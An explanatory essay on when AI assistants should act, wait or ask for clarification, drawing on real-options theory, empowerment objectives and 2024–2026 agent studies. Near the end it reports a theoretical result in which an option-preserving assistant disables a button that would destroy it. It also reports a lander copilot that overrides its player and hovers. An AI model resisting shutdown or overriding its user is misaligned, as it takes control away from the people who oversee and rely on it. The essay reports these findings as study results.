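To choose between acting and waiting, the assistant weighs the loss from delay against the gain from information. At p = 0.8, an hour's delay costs $1 and has an even chance of preventing an expected loss of $3.20, so the expected gain is $1.60 before subtracting the cost. The assistant learns nothing about which town she means from an hour without news, so p and the comparison stay the same. Therefore, no mixed plan, such as waiting two hours and then guessing, is better than the best of the three simple ones. If she were more likely to forward a booking for one town than for the other, silence would be evidence, and the assistant would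 need a belief threshold like the sweetener company's.

The expected loss from acting, (1 − p)R, is also the most that a perfect answer could be worth. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) calls this quantity *expected regret* and uses it to explain when people ask for clarification. In one experiment, 125 people imagined situations such as tending a bar where a customer asks what drinks there are. When the bar had many drinks, participants asked about the customer's preferences more often if those preferences were unclear. When it had only a few, they tended to list them all, and uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked.

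In a second experiment, 118 people rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to ask for clarification or act directly when given a request such as fetching a pot from a cabinet. The rating for asking rose by about 20 points when the request left more than one possible action, but was no higher for three possibilities than for two. When a mistake would be serious, the rating for asking rose by only about 4 points and the rating for acting directly fell by about 7. People therefore respond to the stakes in the direction the theory predicts. The size of the response is harder to judge, because the participants only imagined the mistakes and faced no consequences.

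### What would change the decision

The next table changes one feature of the example at a time, with p at 0.8. The last column gives the best choice when the assistant can't ask.

| Change | Act | Wait | Ask | Best choice | Best without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.20 | $2.00 | $0.50 | Ask | Wait |
| The goal almost never reveals itself (q = 0.01) | $3.20 | $100.00 | $0.50 | Ask | Act |
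| She can exchange a wrong ticket for $2 | $0.40 | $2.00 | $0.50 | Act | Act |
| The coach may sell out, at a cost of $10 | $3.20 | $3.64 | $0.50 | Ask | Act |

As q approaches zero, the cost of waiting grows without limit. With two possible towns, the best guess is right at least half the time, so acting on it costs at most $8 on average. Waiting is therefore never better than guessing once q falls below 0.125. But if a developer sets d, the cost of delay, to zero, waiting appears free however small q is, and the assistant will keep waiting for news that may never come. The investor whose project had a δ of zero had the same problem.

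An exchange fee of $2 reduces R from $16 to $2, which makes acting better than asking. A question takes up her time whether or not the assistant's guess was right, while buying the ticket without asking costs her the fee only if the guess was wrong. The assistant also learns from her correction which town she meant. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues include this benefit in the value of acting by estimating what the assistant would achieve on a second attempt and subtracting the effort that the correction takes.

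This works only if she notices the mistake in time. If she catches only half of the wrong tickets before the exchange period ends, an average mistake costs $9 and acting costs $1.80, so the assistant should ask. An assistant that silently changes a setting or deletes an old file has less reason to rely on corrections than one that shows her the ticket.

In the last row, there is a 10 percent chance each hour that the coach sells out before her goal becomes clear, and she then has to spend $10 more on a train. If this chance is h and the loss is L, waiting costs (d + hL)/(h + q − hq), or $3.64, which is slightly more than the cost of guessing. If she has until tonight to buy a ticket and the assistant can't reach her, it must either guess now or not buy one at all. Guessing then costs $3.20 and doing nothing costs $10, so the assistant should buy the ticket even though its guess is wrong one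 time in five.

### The price of a question

A busy person may not answer at once. Suppose she has an even chance of replying each hour, and the assistant may still learn her goal without a reply in the meantime. The assistant then has a 75 percent chance each hour of learning the goal either way, so asking costs $0.50 plus an average of $1.33 in higher fares. The total of $1.83 is still less than the $2 cost of waiting without asking.

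Wang and colleagues study this overlap using an agent that can search old records for the answer, send a question, or get on with other parts of the task. It can also keep searching after it asks and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. They prove that when the agent has no other work left, the best policy depends only on how many searches have failed. In their example, each period of delay costs 1, each search costs 0.1, each answer costs the person 1, and she is available half the time. The agent should ask at once if interrupting her costs 1.5 or less, but only after three failed searches if it costs 8.

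An agent with other work to do may be right to ask sooner, because it can work while it waits for the person's reply. In another of their examples, when one unit of other work remains, the best first step changes from searching to asking, and the chance that the person has to answer a question rises from 50 to 75 percent. How rarely an assistant asks is therefore a poor way to judge it.

When several agents share one person, the loss from asking a question also depends on what else is waiting for her. Suppose two agents can't continue without an answer, one loses 4 units of value per period of delay and the other loses 1, and she is available half the time. The less urgent question waits two extra periods on average, so the loss from sharing her attention is 2 units. Wang and colleagues prove that no score based on each task alone can always put the questions in the best order. So the assistant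 buying the coach ticket may be right to ask on a quiet day and guess on a busy one. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) measures how much the timing of a question within a task also matters.

### Rules that ignore later learning

An assistant can account for its uncertainty and still misjudge the value of waiting. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying et al., 2024) describes CLIPS, an assistant that infers a person's goal from what she does and says, then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across the possible goals. In one puzzle, the person asks it to unlock a red door, but there are two. CLIPS prefers the door that leads to both a blue gem and a green one, because that door is useful for more of the goals she may have. This keeps her options open, although CLIPS doesn't calculate *empowerment*,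 a measure of how many outcomes a person can reliably bring about, which some other assistants maximize.

CLIPS did much better than assistants that took instructions literally or used only her words or only her actions. Those assistants needed plans 1.26 to 1.68 times as long. But CLIPS evaluates each action with a shortcut that assumes the goal will be known immediately afterwards. In the coach example, the shortcut would put the cost of waiting at $1, one hour's rise in the fare, however unlikely the assistant was to learn the goal in that hour. At p = 0.9, the assistant would wait to avoid the $1.60 cost of guessing, although waiting really costs $2. With q at 0.01, it would repeat this mistake every hour, for about 100 hours on average.

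An assistant that assumes it will learn nothing later makes the opposite mistake. It counts an hour's wait as $1 wasted, so at p = 0.8 it guesses at a cost of $3.20 when waiting would have cost $2. In their tests, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fixed CLIPS's beliefs before it started to act, so that it had the same information as the human raters. They write that assistants should plan ahead to gather information, including by asking questions.

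The rule that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues propose does this, but it looks only one step ahead, which they list as a limitation. One step is enough for the coach ticket, where one answer settles everything, but the rule can undervalue a question whose main use is to show what to ask next.

Another common method is to keep asking until the assistant reaches a fixed level of confidence, regardless of what a mistake would cost. If a question costs $0.50, the right threshold is about 0.97 for the nonrefundable ticket and 0.75 for the one she can exchange for $2. An assistant that uses 0.9 for both will guess too soon on the first ticket and ask unnecessary questions about the second. A firm that uses one hurdle rate for all its projects similarly misjudges both the safe and the risky ones.

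### The option belongs to the person

The coach example assumes that the person wants the assistant to buy the ticket as soon as it knows the town. She may prefer to compare departure times or make the choice herself. Unlike a firm that invests, an assistant that acts uses up someone else's option.

The calculation can include this if p is the probability that she wants this outcome and wants the assistant to bring it about. Suppose the assistant is 98 percent sure of the town, but there is an independent 10 percent chance that she wanted to decide for herself and would mind a purchase as much as a wrong ticket. The probability that buying is right falls to about 0.88, and the expected cost of acting rises from $0.32 to $1.89. The assistant should then ask, even though it is almost sure of the destination.

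Ownership also affects incentives, because the person bears the consequences of delays and mistakes and the assistant does not. The assistance game avoids this problem by assuming that the assistant shares the person's goal. In practice, a developer who penalizes only wrong acts will encourage an assistant to wait and ask too much, while rewarding only finished tasks will encourage it to guess.

Tewari cites Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal's warning that not every decision made in stages is a real option. The holder needs a credible right, a limited loss and a real decision to make later. The person waiting for her ticket has the right, but nothing limits her loss while the fare keeps rising, and there will be a later decision only if the assistant returns to the question. An assistant that chooses to wait should therefore decide at the start how long to wait and what it will do if nothing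 has happened by then.

### Costs that no market prices

A trader can calculate the cost of holding an option from share prices, dividends and interest rates. The inconvenience of buying a coach ticket late has no market price, so the assistant has to estimate d, q, R and k.

Firms have a milder version of this problem. *Optimal Stopping under Model Ambiguity* (2019) notes that the asset behind a real option may be impossible to trade or fully observe, which often leaves a range of plausible values instead of one. *Model Risk in Real Option Valuation* (2018) finds that the standard method can give values that are far too high or too low, and very often recommends investing later than more realistic assumptions would justify. In an example from *Getting real with real options*, the exercise threshold is about 1.75 when the project's value moves almost exactly with a traded asset, but only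 about 1.20 when the two are unrelated. An assistant that uses thresholds from models that assume perfect hedging could therefore wait too long.

The assistant can compare the expected values of its plans directly, without a market, as Pindyck's investor can when nobody trades widgets. But the comparison is only as reliable as the estimates. If d could be anything from $0.20 to $2, waiting costs between $0.40 and $4. At p = 0.8, guessing costs $3.20, so the assistant can't tell whether waiting is better. Asking a question costs $0.50 whatever d is, which is never more than $0.10 above the cheapest choice. When the person is easy to reach, an assistant can often decide well without knowing exactly what delay costs her.

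### When the assistant is overconfident

An assistant's estimate of p may be wrong too. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.98 to its guess, but such guesses are right only 85 percent of the time. It buys the ticket without asking because the expected cost seems to be $0.32. The true expected cost is $2.40, which is $1.90 more than the cost of asking. If the assistant instead assigns 0.85 to a guess that is right 98 percent of the time, it asks a needless question, which costs the person only $0.18 more than not asking. An assistant that doubts its calibration should therefore lean toward asking, as long as a question costs much less than a mistake.

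Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that the probabilities a language model assigns to text are often sensitive to things that don't affect its meaning, such as typos and length. So they have the model score a small set of possible intentions instead, five in their question-answering tests. If the person's actual intention isn't in that set, the assistant can be very confident and still be wrong.

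The person can also give a wrong answer, for example because she misread the question. Both the coach example and the model of Wang and colleagues leave this out. If her answers are right 90 percent of the time, the assistant can ask, act if the answer matches its guess, and otherwise wait for more evidence. At p = 0.8 this plan costs about $1.34, still less than waiting or guessing.

### Harms without a common scale

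We could compare the choices in the coach example because fares, wasted tickets and interruptions all have a price in dollars. Suppose instead that the person asks an assistant to free up space on her computer, and it must either delete a set of old letters or leave her without room for tomorrow's work. She may not be able to say how many hours of work the letters are worth.

The calculation represents what someone wants by a single number. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that this assumes her preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two outcomes, she prefers one or is indifferent. If her preferences are incomplete, R has no correct value, however much the assistant learns about her.

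The assistant can still check whether its decision would be the same under every weighting she would accept as reasonable. Suppose losing the letters could count as anything from $16 to $1,000. If the assistant is less than about 97 percent sure, asking a $0.50 question is better than guessing under every weighting. Guessing is better under every weighting only if the assistant is more than 99.95 percent sure. Between those levels the answer depends on the weighting, but asking costs at most $0.50 more than guessing, while guessing could have an expected cost of up to about $31. If the assistant can't reach her, the choice between acting and waiting may also depend on the weighting. It should then look for an action that avoids the comparison, such as moving the letters to another disk.

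### Leaving irreversible acts to people

Li argues that the irreversibility of a decision is itself a reason for a person, rather than an AI system, to make it. Li's examples include a judge who publishes a sentence and an oncologist who commits a patient to chemotherapy. According to Li, an AI system that maximizes expected value treats such a decision as a single calculation, gives too little weight to what the decision rules out, and commits too early. Li cites Dixit and Pindyck, and Arrow and Fisher, in support, and recommends "human-in-the-lead", in which a person does the task and AI supports her with analysis and drafts.

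Real options theory supports the warning about single calculations, but not the conclusion that maximizing expected value is the wrong method. Pindyck's widget investor maximizes expected value and goes wrong only if she leaves out the option of waiting. An assistant makes the same mistake if it compares only acting with doing nothing, but not if it also considers waiting and asking. People make it too, including the students who invested too soon in the laboratory. Li also leaves out the loss from delay, even though a positive quasi-option value is not enough to justify waiting.

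Expecting to learn more does not always call for more caution, either. When a decision is a matter of degree, such as how many nights of a trip an assistant should book today, *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) concludes that only a restricted class of preferences seems to favor committing to less now, whatever kind of news is expected.

For very costly mistakes, the exercise rule gives nearly the same advice as Li. If a wrong act costs $16,000 and a question still costs $0.50, the assistant should act without asking only if it would be wrong less than once in 32,000 cases. Few assistants could show they are this reliable. The two approaches differ when the person can't be reached and delay does harm. If a shop's freezer fails overnight, an assistant that waits for the sleeping owner to decide whether to sell the stock is in effect choosing to lose it.

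Li's objection to human review is harder to answer. People who check an AI system's recommendations tend to accept them uncritically, even when they are wrong. If the person approves whatever ticket the assistant suggests, the assistant learns nothing from her approval. At p = 0.8, asking for approval costs $0.50 and leaves the $3.20 risk unchanged, so it is worse than buying the ticket without asking. The assistant should instead ask her which Newport she means.

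Asking an open question helps only if the person already has an answer. In Li's account of cancer treatment, the patient forms her wishes only while talking with the physician. The act-wait-ask calculation doesn't apply here because it assumes a fixed goal that the assistant could discover. The patient therefore has to take part in the decision, however well the assistant can predict it. Li gives a separate reason for involving the person in tasks such as signing a routine tax return. An AI system could easily prepare the return, but the law requires a person to answer for it, and greater confidence in the figures doesn't remove that requirement.

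## Assistants built to maximize a person's options

The act-wait-ask rule requires an estimate of what the person wants, and sometimes the assistant has no good estimate. Some researchers therefore build assistants that don't guess the person's goal and instead try to increase the number of things she can do. They usually measure this with *empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005.

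### Counting outcomes in bits

A person's empowerment in a state s is the largest possible mutual information between her next T actions, A, and the state that follows them, S_T:

E(s) = max I(A; S_T | s)

A person's empowerment is the maximum mutual information between her actions and their result. Mutual information is how much an observer would learn about the result from knowing her actions, and the maximum is over all the probabilities she could assign to her actions. If each action determines the result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results she can bring about. Someone who can reliably reach eight outcomes has three bits, because 2³ is 8, and someone who gets the same outcome whatever she does has zero.

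Outcomes count only to the extent that she controls them. If chance picks one of the eight, she has zero bits. If she has two buttons for two outcomes, and each button produces the wrong outcome 10 percent of the time, she has about 0.53 bits instead of one. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) give the example of a robot that can open four doors for a person. One door is too small for the person and two lead to the same place, so opening all four gives the person no more empowerment than opening the right two.

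### The ticket that the assistant never buys

Suppose a person can buy a nonrefundable coach ticket to any of eight towns, and her assistant can also buy one for her. Before anyone buys a ticket, she has three bits of empowerment. Once the assistant buys one, only one outcome is left and she has zero bits. She loses the same three bits whether or not the assistant picks the town she wanted, because the formula doesn't include her preferences. An assistant scored only on her empowerment therefore lowers its score by giving her exactly what she wants.

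The assistant's score includes no income from reaching the person's goal, so the assistant resembles the holder of Merton's option on a share that pays no dividend, which is never worth exercising early. This comparison is an inference from the two definitions, not an experimental finding.

The assistant's position is worse than the option holder's. On the last day, the holder exercises if the share is worth more than the exercise price. The assistant has no reason to buy a ticket even on the last day of sales, because it expects a score of zero tomorrow whether the person has a ticket to one town or has to stay at home.

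The score does fall if waiting removes some of her options. When one of the eight coaches sells out, it drops from 3 bits to about 2.8, but buying a ticket would still reduce it to zero. A longer time horizon may help more, because the score would then include what she can do after she arrives. The assistant could then have a reason to buy a ticket, but it would choose the town with the most options, which may not be the one she wants to visit.

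### Clearing a path and landing a spacecraft

In their early test of the idea, Du and colleagues added a weighted empowerment term to an ordinary reward rather than using empowerment as the only objective. In their first experiment, a simulated person tries to walk to a goal square on a grid but is trapped by heavy blocks. The assistant can move the blocks and see where the person is, but it can't see the goal.

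Du and colleagues compared this assistant with others that inferred the goal from the person's movements. They ran 100 trials in each condition. The average number of steps excludes trials where the person never reached the goal.

| Assistant | Success from a corner | Steps | Success from the center | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
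| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers the goal from all possible squares | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.80 |

Inferring the goal works better when the set of possible goals is small and includes the right one. The person then always succeeds, and from the center takes about half as many steps as with the empowerment assistant. When the set is large or omits the right goal, the inferring assistant sometimes moves a block onto the goal. The person waits beside the block, which gives the assistant no new evidence, and both stay stuck until the trial ends at 1,000 steps.

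The empowerment assistant avoids this because moving the block away gives the person more places to go. It also avoids the ticket problem because the person walks to the goal without help once the path is clear. The assistant never has to choose one outcome and give up the others.

That separation disappears when both control the same vehicle, as in the second experiment. Twenty people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program could override the player's controls but had no information about where the flags were. Each person played 50 rounds with a copilot trained with an empowerment bonus and 50 with one trained without it. The bonus was a rough substitute for empowerment, based on how widely the spacecraft's final positions varied in ten random simulations. Players landed successfully in 33 percent of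 rounds with the bonus and 17 percent without it.

Both copilots also earned a reward for landing at the flags. Du and colleagues gave the bonus for open options a weight of only 0.001, and found that if the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, which could prevent landing altogether. They attribute this to too much emphasis on stability, but we would also expect it from an assistant that values open options and gets too little reward for using one.

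### Code suggestions that stop at a decision

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied empowerment to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. They reasoned that a programmer has little influence over what the program will become while writing predictable text, so the assistant should write that text and stop when the programmer has a real choice to make.

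To train the assistant, the researchers took existing programs, cut each one at a random point, and had a language model estimate the probability of the text that followed. The assistant learned to produce the longest piece of that text whose total probability was above 2^(−η), where the researchers choose η. This threshold is about 80 percent when η is 0.32 and about 6 percent when η is 4.

Ellis and colleagues derive this rule from empowerment, but it is a confidence threshold and doesn't measure the programmer's options. The assistant acts whenever the next piece of text is predictable enough, so nothing in the rule makes it wait forever.

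The derivation also gives only an upper limit on how much the programmer's next word can influence the rest of the program, and that limit depends on how unpredictable the word is. A predictable word must therefore have little influence, but an unpredictable one doesn't necessarily have much. A variable's name, for instance, can be hard to guess and make no difference to what the program does.

Ellis and colleagues tested the assistants on 554 programming problems, with another language model playing the programmer. They compared their method with untrained assistants and with assistants trained to write suggestions of fixed or random length. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, using η = 0.32 for their method.

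| Assistant model | Llama as programmer: their method | Llama as programmer: best alternative | Gemma as programmer: their method | Gemma as programmer: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2 | 17.0 | 17.6 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 21.8 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 24.9 | 17.4 | 17.0 | 10.1 |

The paper's method did best in all six comparisons, though in one of them its lead, 21.8 percent to 19.8 percent, is about the size of the statistical error. The abstract reports an average improvement of 192 percent over an assistant trained on fixed-length suggestions, but that figure fits only one result, in which the success rate rose from 9.7 to 28.2 percent. For the same pair of models, the improvement over the best alternative was 66 percent.

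Ellis and colleagues also had 18 people solve a programming problem with two assistants, without telling them which was which. One used the new method with η at 4. The other was an untrained model that could write up to 20 tokens, or pieces of words, at a time. Fourteen people said they would enjoy using the new assistant more. It made fewer suggestions per person (about 208, compared with 333), and they were about half as long. People accepted 8.1 percent of the new assistant's suggestions and 6.2 percent of the other's, and they later deleted less of the text they had accepted from the new one.

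These percentages mean that people accepted slightly fewer suggestions from the new assistant in total, about 17 each instead of 21. Its advantage may therefore be that it interrupts less often. The study can't separate the benefit of fewer, shorter suggestions from the benefit of stopping at the right places.

A threshold as low as 6 percent can be reasonable for code suggestions because a programmer can reject a bad one with a keystroke. Ellis and colleagues expect their approach to extend to assistants that take predictable actions automatically, but the threshold for those actions would have to rise with the harm a mistake could do, as it does for the coach tickets.

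### Keeping one person's options open at another's expense

Keeping an option open for one person can take options away from someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to meet.

In simulations on small grids, an assistant helped a user while a bystander pursued a separate goal. Each of four types of assistant was tested in 100 generated layouts to see whether it left the bystander with less control than an assistant that acted at random. Assistants trained to increase the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's control in 27 to 56 percent of layouts, depending on the type. Assistants that inferred the user's goal reduced it in 49 to 96 percent.

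The difference was largest when the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps. In that setting, the goal-inferring assistant reduced the bystander's control in 96 percent of layouts, compared with 27 percent for the empowerment assistant. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference to remove, while the empowerment assistant had already allowed for random movement when it estimated the user's options.

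In one layout, an empowerment assistant that could push boxes but not pull them stopped on the bystander's goal square and stayed there. When Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to increase the empowerment of both the user and the bystander, the bystander gained control in 52 percent of the layouts where the earlier assistant had done harm, with no significant change in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals. These experiments show that an empowerment score can leave out some of what people lose by waiting, though they don't test when an assistant should act.

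### An objective that discounts late goals

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes a measure that covers everyone the assistant affects and gives the most weight to people with the least power. Unlike ordinary empowerment, the measure also counts delay as a loss. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

Their assistant has a model of how a person would behave if she had each possible goal, but it forms no belief about which goal she actually has. For each goal, it calculates a capability C. This is 1 if the goal is already attained. Otherwise it is γ times the expected value of C at the next step, where γ is a discount factor below 1. A goal that she is certain to reach in n steps therefore has a capability of γⁿ. The person's power, in bits, is

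I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

where the sum is over all her possible goals. The parameter ζ is greater than 1, which favors goals she can reach reliably. Heitzig and Potham suggest a value of 2. Eight goals that she could attain immediately and with certainty would give her three bits, as with empowerment. If chance picked one of the eight, she would have minus three bits, while her empowerment would be zero.

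Now suppose everything takes one step longer. For each goal not yet attained, C is multiplied by γ, so C^ζ is multiplied by γ^ζ. If none of the goals has been attained, the whole sum is multiplied by γ^ζ too, and its logarithm falls by

ζ·log₂(1/γ)

At γ = 0.95 and ζ = 2, she loses about 0.15 bits for each step of delay. The loss is slightly smaller if she has already attained some possible goals, because her capability for those goals stays at 1. For example, if staying at home is a ninth possible goal and each of the eight towns is one step away, she loses about 0.13 bits for another step of delay.

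Waiting now lowers her power, but this loss differs from the forgone-return rate δ in the exercise rule because it is the same whether she must be in Newport tonight or is just browsing. If the assistant delays her access to only one of the eight towns by a step, her power falls by about 0.02 bits, whether that is the town she wants or one she would never visit.

The discount also gives the assistant no reason to choose for her. With eight towns each one step away, her options measure about 2.85 bits, which would fall to zero if the assistant bought a ticket on its own initiative.

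### Letting the person decide when to act

Heitzig and Potham have a good answer to this problem. The assistant can make commitments and let the person choose among them. In one of their examples, the assistant labels each of several buttons with a policy it must follow once she presses that button. It tries to choose policies that together cover her possible goals well, and she presses the button that best serves her actual goal.

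In the coach ticket example, the assistant could offer a button for each town. If it will buy the ticket one step after she presses a button, she has the full 2.85 bits. If only the assistant can buy tickets and it never does, she can't reach any of the towns. The objective measures what she can bring about given how the assistant will respond, so it favors an assistant that follows her orders.

The discount also gives the assistant a reason to promise prompt service. If the buttons took five steps longer to work, she would have only about 2.1 bits.

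In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) had already explained why such an assistant would make promises even without guessing a person's goal. Their assistant assumes she plans for the worst action it hasn't ruled out. Each promise rules out some actions, so she can plan with more confidence.

This arrangement leaves the decision to exercise the option with the person who owns it. It works well if she knows what she wants, finds it among the choices and is there to choose. She could also prepare for her absence by choosing a policy, such as having the assistant buy the Newport ticket at six o'clock if she hasn't replied. But if nobody arranged this and the assistant can't reach her, it has no estimate of her goal to justify buying the ticket, even if her goal is obvious.

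The assistant may also hesitate after a person gives an order. Heitzig and Potham point out that obeying an irreversible command ends her chance to change her mind, so a delay lets her keep that power for longer. The possibility that she gave the command by mistake is a better reason to check.

In their example, a person who wants either A or B gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time. The assistant decides in advance how many confirmations to require, and starts again if her answers disagree. At γ = 0.99, her capability is 0.89 if it obeys immediately, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two, so asking for one is best. At γ = 0.9, it should obey immediately. It will eventually obey in either case, because otherwise she could reach neither goal. The best number of confirmations depends on γ and her error rate, not on how urgently she needs this outcome.

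Another of their examples gives the person a button that pauses the assistant and one that destroys it. For most parameter values, the assistant disables the second button, because destroying it would permanently deprive her of its help. It usually leaves the pause button working, unless she is too likely to use it or would lose too much help while the assistant was paused. An assistant that protects her future options can therefore take away one she wants to use now.

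Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle ground in which the assistant forms beliefs about her goals and weights each goal by its probability. We can then derive an exercise threshold from their formula. Suppose the assistant assigns probability p to its best guess about the town. Buying a ticket there now gives her log₂ p bits. If the assistant waits for her to choose and buys the ticket one step later, every town has a capability of γ, which gives her log₂ γ^ζ bits.

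Buying at once gives her more power just after the assistant's choice if p is greater than γ^ζ, which is about 0.90 with the same parameters. By this measure, an assistant that is 98 percent sure should buy the ticket, and one that is 80 percent sure should wait. The threshold falls to about 0.54 if her answer would take five steps longer. It doesn't depend on what a wrong ticket costs, unless the list of possible goals distinguishes reaching Newport from reaching Newport without wasting $16.

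## Asking, waiting and committing in tests of AI agents

When an assistant buys a nonrefundable coach ticket, anything it learns afterwards comes too late. But on a longer job, an *AI agent* (a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps) can start work on a guess and still use an answer that arrives halfway through. The answer is usually worth less by then, because the agent may have to throw away some of its work. In 2026 researchers measured this loss and proposed several rules for when an agent should ask, wait or commit.

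### What a late answer is worth

For *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Anmol Gulati and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers ran agents more than 6,000 times on 84 tasks with some information missing. The agents couldn't ask for it, but the researchers supplied it in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message came after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the steps the same model averaged with complete instructions.

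The next table covers two of the three sets of tasks. In MCP-Atlas, agents use software tools to complete short tasks of 6 to 20 steps. In SWE-Bench Pro, they repair real computer programs. Goal information is what the person wants the agent to produce, input information is where to find the data, and a constraint is a rule the result must follow. Each figure is the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

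| When the agent receives the information | MCP-Atlas: goal | MCP-Atlas: input | SWE-Bench Pro: goal | SWE-Bench Pro: input | SWE-Bench Pro: constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
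| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal 10 percent of the way through a task is almost as good as knowing it from the start. Most of the benefit is gone by 30 percent, and all of it by 70 percent. One task asked for data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, which meant CSV, but without that detail the models chose JSON. When the correction came halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five steps. When it came at 90 percent, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

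Input information loses its value more slowly, partly because agents can find some of it themselves. An agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records can look through the database until it finds them. An answer still helps, but the agent's earlier steps are not all wasted.

Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a simple bound. The value of an answer is at most its value at the start, multiplied by the share of the agent's steps so far that did not depend on the missing information. The bound treats the work on the other steps as unrecoverable, like a sunk cost. This is too pessimistic when steps are easy to redo. Code is often easy to rewrite, which may be why late answers still helped on SWE-Bench Pro.

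According to the paper's abstract, an agent that gets any kind of clarification after the midpoint does worse than one that never asks. The SWE-Bench Pro results contradict this. Even 90 percent of the way through, learning a constraint raised success from 0.56 to 0.68, and late goal and input information also helped. On MCP-Atlas, late goal information made no real difference. Late input information looked harmful there, but the gap between 0.25 and 0.33 is only about two cases out of 28.

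All the samples are small. The MCP-Atlas goal column covers 18 cases, each one task attempted by one model. Success fell from 14 cases to 9 when the information arrived at 30 percent instead of 10 percent, and then only to 7 with later arrival. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found no significant benefit from information that arrived later than 30 percent. At 30 percent, they found a significant benefit only for goals and constraints, on tasks the agent was expected to fail without the information. The evidence is therefore much better for settling the goal early on short tasks than for any precise deadline.

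An agent that learns the goal late also has to decide how much of its work to keep. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) derives a threshold for plans that break partway through. The agent should repair shallow damage but start again after deep damage, or give up if even a new plan would not be worthwhile. When one step breaks in a 20-step plan, the agent must recheck 10.5 steps on average if each step depends on the one before, but only one if the steps are independent. Because revising a plan takes effort, the agent should sometimes keep a plan it would not choose if starting from scratch, which is the same hysteresis as in Dixit's active firm. If language models make replanning almost effortless, the only reason to keep an old plan is that other people or agents rely on it. Tewari, of the investment firm Omega Venture Partners, checked these results numerically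 within the model but ran no experiments with agents.

### How often agents ask when they can

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions in which agents were free to ask questions, 100 with each of three models. The sessions used simulated office tasks from the third set, TheAgentCompany. The instructions warned the agents that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it.

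OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of its sessions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in none. In sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43 percent of the way through and Claude's came 50 percent of the way through. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but succeeded less often, in 3 percent of its sessions compared with Claude's 11 percent. The models differ in many other ways, however, so these results don't isolate the effect of asking questions.

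GPT-5.2 asked a question in half the sessions, which the researchers classify as asking too much. That rate is not obviously excessive, because every task had something missing, although an agent could complete some of them anyway.

The researchers also conclude that no model asked at the best time, but that is hard to establish from these tasks. When the researchers supplied goal information on TheAgentCompany themselves, success was between 0.08 and 0.12 regardless of when they supplied it, and 0.12 when they never did. The tasks were so difficult that even agents with complete instructions rarely succeeded. The sessions are therefore better evidence of how often these models ask than of what they lose by asking late.

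All the models date from late 2025, and newer ones may ask differently. The best time to ask may change less if it depends mainly on the task. The researchers report that the models' results across tasks and timings were strongly correlated on TheAgentCompany, which supports this idea. But the correlation would also be high if some tasks were too hard for every model, whenever the information came.

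### Deciding first about what will expire

The agents in these experiments kept working on everything while information was missing. An agent could instead settle the parts of a job that can't wait and leave the rest open. In *When to Commit and When to Defer*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) study this choice using what they call a *maturing Markov decision process*. At each stage, the agent knows more than before, but some actions have expired. Actions that will still be available at the next stage are called *persistent*.

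The main theorem compares three ways to use a persistent action. The agent can take the best one now, choose one now but carry it out at the next stage, or wait for the news and then choose. The delay loss is the difference in value between the first two plans, which was $27 for the widget factory. The information gain is the difference between the last two, which was about $114. Under the theorem, if the information gain is at least as large as the delay loss, the agent only needs to consider expiring actions at the current stage and can leave all the persistent ones for later.

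For example, an assistant planning a trip might have until midnight to buy a discounted train ticket, while the restaurant will have tables available all week. If the assistant will learn tomorrow how many people are coming, and booking a table then costs nothing extra, tonight it only has to decide whether to buy the ticket. Letting the stage end is one of the expiring actions in the theorem, so the theorem doesn't justify paying to keep a door simply because it is about to vanish, as some players did in Shin and Ariely's game.

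If the delay loss is larger than the information gain, the agent should also consider any persistent action that is better than the best expiring one. This rule is true almost by definition, but to use it the agent must rule out persistent actions without first solving the whole problem. Liu and colleagues do this by calculating upper and lower bounds on each action's value.

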